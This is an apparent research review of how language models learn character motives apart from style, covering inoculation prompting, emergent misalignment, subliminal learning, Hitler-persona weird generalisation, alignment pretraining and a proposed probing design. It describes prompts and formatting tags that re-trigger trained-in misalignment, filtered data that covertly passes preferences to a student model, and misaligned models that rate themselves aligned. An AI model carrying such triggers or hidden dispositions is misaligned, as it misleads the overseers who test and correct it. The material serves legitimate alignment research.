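In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish did, even though those three words don't refer to a language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The effect seems to depend on what the prompt leads the model to expect from the speaker.

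Their explanation is that a prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's default behaviour to change. That would also account for the educational control, where the student's request for insecure code makes the answer unsurprising. But the two prompts imply opposite motives. The student's request gives the Assistant an innocent reason for writing the code, while the evil prompt gives it a malicious one that applies only in conversations with that prompt. Both protect the default Assistant, so the method provides less evidence about whether a model recognises good intentions than about whether it attributes the unusual behaviour to the prompt or to the Assistant in general.

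The result is still encouraging for the idea that what a character wants can be separated from how it sounds during learning. Training on the same answers, with the same vocabulary and tone, gave the default Assistant different dispositions depending on what else could explain those answers. The result also suggests that motives are not a special case, since the method separates malice from insecure code in much the same way that it separates Spanish from capital letters.

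### Removed or hidden?

A model that learns it is evil only when a prompt says so can still act evil. Tan and colleagues found that several prompts could bring the behavior back, including, to their surprise, "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and argue that standard tests can miss it.

The educational control had the same problem in GPT-4.1. After this training, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included a note about preparing class materials, as the training requests had. The figure for GPT-4o with the note was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without the note.

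Results varied widely in an experiment with a specific identity. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes it claim to be Hitler when a question includes an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed on one model, which the researchers excluded from the following tests. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but raised the rate to 90% in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" made the claims return.

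The last of these prompts shares most of its words with the one used in training but has the opposite meaning. This suggests that the models had associated the character with the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. The wording had come to trigger the character's motive, much as the sea had in the recipe experiment.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested how far a prompt's wording explains whether it triggers the trained behavior. They used inoculation prompting to train two Qwen 2.5 models on five sets of bad advice. With no system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% when given the evil prompt from training. However, a request to be evil can also elicit some harmful answers from a model without this training.

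The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared two methods of predicting how much misalignment each would cause. The baseline method used a text encoder to compute the cosine between the new prompt and the training prompt. The other method computed the cosine between the language model's activations just before it answered and its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The table shows how well each method ranked the prompts, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

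| Behaviour and model | Activations | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text encoder does fairly well on misalignment, so a good part of the pattern is in the wording, though the activations contain something more. Its failure on capital letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because some prompts told the model not to use capitals, and an instruction and its opposite can have very similar vectors, as "happy" and "sad" do.

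The comparison may also favour the activations somewhat, since the researchers could choose the best layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, activations predicted misalignment best at layer 16 and capital letters best at layer 27, close to the output. Kwon and colleagues think this is because misalignment is more abstract than formatting. If so, disposition and format can be read from the activations at least partly separately. The results are correlational, however, and don't show that the activations cause the behaviour to return.

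Conditional misalignment weakens the case for inoculation as a safety measure more than the case for separability. The default Assistant behaves differently after inoculated training, which is what separation in learning requires. But the model as a whole hasn't unlearned the motive, and a later user can bring it back by accident. Training on answers the model itself wrote under the inoculation prompt helps in some cases. With trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers, it lowered GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and eliminated it under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning.

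### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If training on bad advice turns the Assistant into a villain, its description of itself should change as well. Some evidence supports this. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between models' actual and self-reported harmfulness.

That correlation masks a split between datasets. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found the split in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by training versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions got at least one clearly harmful answer. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

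Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions, those trained on security advice to 97%, and those trained on legal advice to 92%, yet they all chose the aligned description every time. Weckauff and colleagues call the first pattern a coherent persona and the second an inverted persona.

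The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers alongside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split in both tests, though less sharply:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Recognised its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
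| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% |

Training changed the models' conduct in all six cases but their described motives in only three. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment in every model, so the two could in principle change separately.

But a character can be coherent and still behave harmfully while describing itself as aligned. The exploitative doctor, for example, would call himself honest and deny having recommended needless scans. Training on insecure code might produce a hypocrite, while training on risky financial advice might produce a villain who admits to being one. Both characters would be coherent but have different attitudes to honesty.

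The inverted models' self-ratings count against hypocrisy as a full explanation. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), these models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A model that was lying carefully would have rated itself near 0. As Weckauff and colleagues suggest, training may instead have strengthened harmful habits and left the self-description mostly unchanged. Applying a dishonesty probe while the models describe themselves might help distinguish the two explanations.

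On either reading, a character's statements about its aims are a poor measure of whether training has changed them. Nobody has yet identified what the three datasets in each group have in common. Both groups include advice, so the difference between them can't simply be code versus conversation.

### Blurred characters and harmless data

Costa and Vicente doubt that emergent misalignment is only a matter of the model choosing a darker character. They had each of four models answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They repeated every question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 19% before either kind of training. The same character also answered the same question less consistently.

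The researchers take this as evidence of the persona-model collapse mentioned earlier. They also looked for it in the activations of Qwen3 235B, with 1,000 characters. For each layer, they calculated how many directions effectively account for the differences between characters:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with a variance of 1 each give 4/2 = 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6, because one direction dominates. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave this number unchanged. In the last layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point, and each was run only once.

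"Collapse" may be too strong, because the characters' average answers moved further apart after training on insecure code, by 70% across the four models. Losing the ability to distinguish the characters would more likely bring their answers closer together. Costa and Vicente attribute the increase to answers moving to the extremes, which turns mild disagreements between characters into total ones. If they are right, the characters remain different but lose their nuance.

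Another of their findings is harder to explain as a switch to a villain. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when not playing any role. A hypocritical villain might also rate them highly, but these models tended to rate all the moral values in the questionnaire highly, so they may have lost the ability to give graded answers.

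Much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless training. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average spread in repeated answers. It fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so the spread became 4 times and 2.5 times as large. Answers mostly varied by a single point after training on secure code, but often by two or more after insecure code. Still, narrow training on secure code made the Himalayan guide a less stable character, so training that leaves the Assistant's aims intact can affect how reliably the model plays other characters.

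Even harmless training data can make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned in unrelated conversations. Training on a matching set of popular tastes had no such effect. A taste in music is a preference, so training on one part of what the character wanted also changed other, more important parts.

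Tan and colleagues suspect that the model perceives malicious intent in the odd answers, because the prompt about an evil assistant reduced the effect here too. Another possible explanation is that people who say online that they love dreadful music are often trying to provoke, and the model learned to be provocative in general. One could repeat the training with a prompt that says only that the Assistant has eccentric tastes. If this prompt reduced the effect as much as the evil one did, perceived malice would not be needed to explain the result, and the change in the Assistant's aims would look like a side effect of making it sound unlike itself.

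## Can a disposition be learned from text that does not express it?

Answers that praise out-of-tune recorder solos express a taste, but language models can also acquire tastes from text that expresses none, including lists of numbers. At first, this looks like the cleanest possible separation of motive from surface semantics. Some other training text gives clues to a character without mentioning its aims, and some openly describes what AI systems want and do. The kind of text a model trains on makes a considerable difference to how much else about the character changes along with the disposition.

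### Owls in the numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that one language model can pass a liking for owls to another through number sequences, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They had it continue sequences such as "192, 437, 362" and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never received the owl prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more often than it had before fine-tuning.

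*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. Because training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, they also trained control students on numbers from a model with no special prompt. They confirmed the effect and found that it also held for preferences about people. Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

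The effect is uneven, though. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no transfer. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar variation in models that also process images.

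When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that the filter did not miss anything obvious. Some of the signal still seems to be crude. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a biased teacher's replies began with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers must matter more in those models. A human reader would learn nothing about owls from either the frequencies or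 the order.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and others also showed theoretically that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student that started from the same parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and also has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. After the teacher learns to classify digits, the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at classifying digits.

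With a single output of each kind, the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose a network has one output for numbers and one for owls. Let u list how strongly each parameter affects the number output, and v how strongly each affects the owl output. Teaching the teacher to like owls moves its parameters a small distance ε along v, which changes its number output by ε(u · v). The student trains to match that change, so it moves by ηε(u · v) along u, where η is the size of its training step. Its owl output therefore changes by

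ηε(u · v)(u · v) = ηε(u · v)²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards liking owls or doesn't move at all. For instance, if u · v is −0.6, liking owls lowers the teacher's number output. The student copies the drop, and because it started from the same parameters as the teacher, its owl output rises by 0.36ηε. If it had started from different parameters, the two factors would come from different networks. Their product could then be negative, in which case copying the numbers would make the student like owls less.

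This covers only one small step of training, with a teacher that also acquired its preference through training. The original owl experiment needs a further explanation because its teacher got the preference from a system prompt, which doesn't change the teacher's parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, find that the prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. When a single vector approximates a prompt badly, the student doesn't pick up the prompt's effect. This fits a result in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where prompting the teacher failed to transmit the claim "AI is superior to humans", which involves a relation between two things. Even with simple preferences, prompting had a meaningful effect in only one of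 the four models tested. The swindling doctor's disposition, which depends on who the patient is, might also be too complex to transmit this way.

A shared starting point helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small models and counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table lists median gains among the successful students, in percentage points.

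| Teacher and student | Pythia: successes | Pythia: gain | OLMo: successes | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting parameters, different pre-training data or order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting parameters, same data and order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest success rates were far above chance. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token instead of from sampled numbers, pairs in which teacher and student were the same model had no consistent advantage. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes transfer as unsurprising in that case, because the probabilities contain much more information than the sampled numbers.

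Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is a by-product of a particular training method. Most of these students are trained through an adapter, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each of the network's weight matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. Penalising large changes to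 the parameters and adding more distinct examples also strengthened the transfer.

Feng and colleagues suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that the simplest one here expresses the preference. A student that can change freely may fit the teacher's numbers through many small adjustments, while a constrained student does best with a single broad change that gives it a preference for cats. If that is right, the numbers are linked to the preference by how the network is built, not by what the numbers mean.

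### A liking for owls, or a habit of mentioning them

Subliminal learning therefore partly supports separation during learning, because the student acquires a disposition from training text that contains none of the related topics or vocabulary. But the disposition still has semantic content, since it is about owls or cats. The student also evidently acquires a style from the numbers, along with the preference. Nief and colleagues give the example of a student that answers, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The teacher's prompt included an instruction to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, which concerns style as much as preference.

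It isn't clear that the students prefer anything. Feng and colleagues found that many of them answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in unrelated tasks, such as writing a short story. A character that keeps bringing up owls may just have a favourite topic, and topic is surface semantics. Tang and colleagues found some evidence against this reading. Their students' probability of naming the animal rose much more on questions about preferences than in unrelated contexts. The original experiments also covered misalignment, which is closer to a motive than a fondness for owls is.

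The preference can also depend on the student's name. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. Every training example had a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. The rate was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with one that called the model Qwen; before training it was 8.9%. In students trained under the name Qwen, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A name, which is also part of surface semantics, had therefore come to control whether the preference appeared, even though the training text had nothing to do with wolves.

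### From harmless facts to a whole character

Ordinary prose can contain more hidden meaning than numbers can. In a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and a filter is meant to remove every answer that shows even a subtle sign of it. The student still picks up the preference, even when it is built on a different model from the teacher. According to Feng and colleagues, later checks found that people and language models could often spot traces of the preference in the answers that passed the filter, so the student may be learning from those traces.

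Betley and others planted such clues deliberately in a 2025 paper on "weird generalisation". They showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which identifies him, can make the model adopt his whole character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues followed this up in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* with 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, written as first-person answers. One is that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border, and others concern his favourite music and daily habits. GPT-4.1 answered questions about its name and family as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the facts, and 99% of the time after five.

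Berczi and colleagues found that the facts can have this effect without any training. They put varying numbers of the facts into a conversation with Llama 3.3 70B, and around the sixth fact, the model became more likely than not to identify as Hitler. A sudden switch is expected if each fact multiplies the odds, as in the example of the brusque doctor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the speaker is Hitler start at one in a million and each fact multiplies them by ten. The probability is then about 9% after five facts, 50% after six and 91% after seven, even though every fact is equally informative.

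None of the facts concerns ethics or politics, but Llama's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from about 91 to 74. No sentence in the text expresses Hitler's aims, but the text implies them, because a reader who recognises him knows what he wanted. This counts against separation in learning. The model inferred a whole person, including his aims, from his birthplace and musical taste, as we would expect if models learn characters as bundles of traits.

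A character's traits are less closely linked in some models than in others. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time when given enough facts in the conversation, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, so it adopted his identity more fully than his conduct. The Assistant's own values may have limited how far it behaved like him, as they seem to when models play other villains.

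The Terminator offers a better comparison, because his aims change while his identity doesn't. He is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt placed the question in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time with a single example in the conversation, and the rate levelled off at 70% to 79% with more examples. When the prompt placed it in 1995, the models gave evil answers 2% to 8% of the time. This is as close as the follow-up comes to changing what a character wants without changing who he is. But the change depended on a date, and the model had presumably learned about both versions of him from descriptions of the films.

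Formatting can also determine which character appears. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with ordinary Assistant answers and put tags around only the facts. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. Swapping which answers had tags reversed the pattern. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when the tags were present, then added Assistant answers to the conversation. The rate at which the model identified as Hitler on tagged questions fell from 60% to 0% when those answers had tags, but rose to 72% when they didn't.

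The effect seems to need a well-known character. In the original paper, fine-tuning on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and old-fashioned bird names changed models' behaviour, but the lists had no effect when Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples into a conversation. The model may also only be role-playing. A reader who tried the experiment found that Llama often remarked that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues agreed that characters created within a conversation are largely role-play, and said that early experiments suggest this is less true of fine-tuned ones.

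### Describing how AI systems behave

Pre-training text also contains a great deal of open discussion of how AI systems behave, much of it about AI that deceives people or seizes power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed only in its content about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of added papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a temptation, makes a choice and has reasons for it. The AI always behaves well in one set of these texts and always behaves badly in the other.

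They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

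| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Both sets of documents cover the same kinds of situation in the same genres and differ mainly in what the AI does and why. Topic therefore can't explain the gap between 51% and 9%, so the result is evidence that a described disposition can affect a model's choices independently of topic and style. The effect also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

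However, the test measures something close to what the documents teach. Tice and colleagues say it shows how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so a model could do well by learning a described motive, namely that the AI in such stories picks the honest option. The documents about bad behaviour also had only a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

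In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026), Korbak and others trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents. They then gave these copies, and one trained on neither set, the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. This included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

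On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the models trained on good and bad documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The good documents led to less blackmail in one scenario, but the bad ones led to better scores on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could solve only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the original scenarios, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents.

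OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved. If so, the topic of the documents carried over to new situations rather than the motives they described. The evidence that models can learn motives separately from style by reading open descriptions of them is therefore good only for situations similar to the training text. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because OpenAI added 340 million tokens of these documents after pre-training, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion and included them throughout.

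Description may work better when combined with examples of conduct. Anthropic trained models on documents about the specification they were meant to follow, then on demonstrations of aligned behaviour. In tests of misconduct by AI agents, the misalignment rate fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Neither kind of training alone lowered the rate nearly as much. The trading dispatchers likewise learned different motives from identical decisions, depending on what they had read.

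### What Qwen is said to believe

A model can learn that a character has a trait without showing that trait when it plays the character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by training Qwen3 32B on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen holds a false belief. One set says that Qwen mistakenly thinks lipoic acid plays no part in a certain chemical reaction in cells. If the model is predicting what Qwen would say, it should repeat the mistake when the prompt calls it Qwen, but not when the prompt calls it Claude. If it is only trying to be a helpful assistant, it should give the right answer under either name.

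The results fall between the two. After training, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen under every prompt. It was more likely to assert the belief as its own when a prompt called it Qwen, and most likely when asked to role-play as Qwen. It much less readily adopted harmful errors, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put the documents into the conversation instead of training on them, the model learned what Qwen supposedly believed but didn't adopt the belief. The researchers had expected a stronger effect and call the result negative overall.

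The model's resistance to harmful errors suggests that the Assistant's values limit which descriptions of itself it acts on, although the harmful claims may also have been less believable. The experiments also don't rule out that the model is just obeying, since it may take "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as Qwen reportedly does. Similarly, a model playing Darwin has been found to defend the aether without representing it as true, but in these experiments the character is the model's own default.

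The same method can also change behaviour. After training on documents saying that Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, the model refused more often under the name Qwen than under the name Claude. Documents saying that Qwen often uses the name "Thorne" had a similar effect. In these cases, describing the behaviour without giving examples was enough to produce the disposition. But the two prompts have almost the same wording and tone apart from the names of the models and their developers, so the disposition depended on the character's name.

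## Which experiments could decide the question?

Most experiments on characters in language models have changed a character's motive along with something else. Damien Kross, for example, is crueller than the Assistant, but he is also more theatrical. A crossed design combines every motive with every way of speaking, so researchers can compare characters who differ in only one of the two. No published study seems to have applied this design to the whole question, so the version here is a proposal and its numbers are invented.

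### Two voices and two motives

The smallest version has two surfaces, doctor and pirate, and two motives, helping people and exploiting them, which makes four characters. The texts never name a motive. Each one lists decisions that a character has made, in his own voice, and the model has to infer the motive from them. The doctors' decisions could look like this:

| Patient | Kind doctor | Exploitative doctor |
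|---|---|---|
| Sick, insured | Scan | Scan |
| Sick, uninsured | Scan | No scan |
| Healthy, insured | No scan | Scan |
| Healthy, uninsured | No scan | No scan |

Both doctors order two scans, so the two texts can contain the same words the same number of times and differ only in who gets the scans. The pirates' texts would have the same structure, with merchants who want an escort. The kind pirate escorts merchants sailing through dangerous waters, and the exploitative pirate escorts the rich ones, including those in no danger.

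Researchers would record the activations at the end of the list, before asking about a new patient. If they waited until the model was about to answer, the activations would also contain the answer, and a probe might detect "scan" instead of the motive.

Wu and Shi (2026) carried out part of this design in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They trained probes for four motives on texts about 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that shared a background and differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They then had Gemma 4 12B read about a physician whose colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and compared the probes' readings with the model's own ratings of the physician's motives. On their scale, 1 corresponds to texts that state a motive and 0 to texts that state its opposite.

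The probes had mixed success when the story only implied a motive. A sentence that gave the physician a reason to resent his colleague raised the probe's reading for intent to harm by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. A sentence that made the two men rivals for a position raised the model's rating for self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03, though the margin of error extended to 0.32. A probe trained on stated motives may therefore miss implied ones, a good reason to train probes on choices from the start.

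### Main effects and interaction

With all four characters, researchers can split each activation into parts:

activation = mean + surface effect + motive effect + interaction + noise

The mean is the average over all the characters. The surface effect is what all doctors, or all pirates, have in common regardless of motive. The motive effect is what all kind characters have in common regardless of trade. The interaction is specific to a combination of surface and motive, such as a form of kindness found only in doctors. Noise is the variation between texts about the same character.

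Suppose that researchers find a motive direction using one set of texts, then measure the four characters' average positions along it in another set.

| | Kind | Exploitative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Pirate | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The motive effect is the average of 3.0 and 2.5, which is 2.75. The surface effect is the average of 1.0 and 0.5, or 0.75. The interaction is the difference between the two motive gaps, 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5.

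The interaction measures entanglement, or how much the representation of a motive depends on which character has it. Here it is less than a fifth of the motive effect, so motive and trade are mostly independent along this direction. If the gap between kind and exploitative characters were 3.0 for doctors and −3.0 for pirates, the motive effect would average zero and the interaction would be 6.0. The model would still distinguish the two motives within each trade, but this direction wouldn't represent kindness in general.

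The surface effect may arise because the model represents doctors as kinder than pirates by default, and four decisions are too few to override that default. If so, the effect should shrink when the list grows to 40 decisions. If it stays at 0.75, part of the doctor's manner probably lies along the motive direction.

*Back in Style* (2026) uses the same kind of analysis to study simulated users. It pairs each of two ways of describing a persona with each model that plays it, and the interaction tests whether a richer description helps stronger models more. That study measures only behaviour. Activations have thousands of entries, and a single direction can miss most of an interaction, so researchers would also need to compare the length of the whole interaction vector with that of the whole motive vector. Noise makes both vectors look longer than they are, so researchers should repeat the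 calculation with shuffled labels to see what length arises by chance. They should also add more trades, since doctors and pirates may be an unusual pair.

### What each possibility predicts

The table lists four tests that could use these characters and the result we would expect from each if motive and surface semantics are fully, partly or not at all independent.

| Test | Full independence | Partial independence | No independence |
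|---|---|---|---|
| Train a motive probe on doctors and test it on pirates | It works equally well on both | It works less well on pirates, but better than a text encoder | It does no better on pirates than a text encoder |
| Erase surface and read motive, then the reverse | Each survives the loss of the other | One or both become harder to read | Erasing either removes both |
| Swap the motive component between characters | Choices change and style doesn't | Choices change and style shifts somewhat | Choices change only if style changes as much |
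| Train the same ordinary behaviour from different motives | The models differ along the motive direction and sound alike | They differ along the motive direction and somewhat in style | They differ in motive only if they also differ in style |

The results needn't all fall in one column, because a motive can be separable in readout without being separable in control or in learning.

### From doctors to pirates

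A probe that separates kind doctors from exploitative ones proves little by itself, because language models keep many kinds of text apart. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied 11 models and found that linear boundaries could separate their representations of six scientific topics. The separation became clearer under prompts that elicited structured reasoning or alignment behaviour, even when the surface content stayed the same. A harder test is whether a probe trained only on doctors can also separate kind pirates from exploitative ones.

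In the invented example, a probe trained on doctors would put its threshold at 0.5, halfway between the doctors' scores of 2.0 and −1.0. It would classify both pirates correctly, since they score 1.0 and −1.5. But if every pirate scored 1.0 lower, the kind pirate would score 0.0 and the probe would misclassify him as exploitative, even though the gap between the pirates was the same. Researchers should therefore also measure how often the probe ranks a kind pirate above an exploitative one, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

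A probe could also fail to transfer even if the model has a shared representation of motive. Raw activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on them can easily rely on something peculiar to medicine. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a way to limit this by training probes for deception and sycophancy only on the activations' positions along the main directions in which personas differ. These probes generalised better to other datasets than probes on raw activations did. If neither kind of probe transferred from doctors to pirates, that would be stronger evidence against a shared representation of motive.

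### Erasing one and looking for the other

Linear concept erasure changes activations so that no linear probe can detect a chosen label. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. To erase surface, then, researchers need to give doctors and pirates the same average activation while changing everything else as little as possible. LEACE, the method named in the title, does this with

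r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here x is an activation and m is the average activation. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the part related to the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x.

Suppose the invented activations have a second coordinate, 1 for doctors and −1 for pirates. Erasing surface sets this coordinate to 0 for everyone. It also subtracts 0.375, half of the surface effect, from the doctors' motive readings and adds 0.375 to the pirates'. The kind and exploitative doctors are now at 1.625 and −1.375, and the pirates at 1.375 and −1.125. Both trades average 0.125, so a linear probe can't separate them. The gap between kind and exploitative characters is still 3.0 for doctors and 2.5 for pirates, so the erasure has preserved the motive information.

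The interaction also remains. Among kind characters, the doctor's reading is 0.25 higher than the pirate's, and among exploitative characters it is 0.25 lower. Someone who knows a character's motive can therefore still infer something about his trade from the reading. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two labels as independent as two coin tosses. A representation that records only whether the labels match reveals nothing about either one by itself, but anyone who also knows one label can work out the other. Researchers should therefore also check what a probe can detect among kind and exploitative characters separately.

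He et al. prove that when two labels are correlated, linear erasure can't remove one both overall and within each value of the other without also destroying the linear signal for the other label. In their chest X-ray example, about 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE had erased information about the tube, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. An experiment with mostly kind doctors and mostly exploitative pirates would have the same problem, so all four characters should be equally common.

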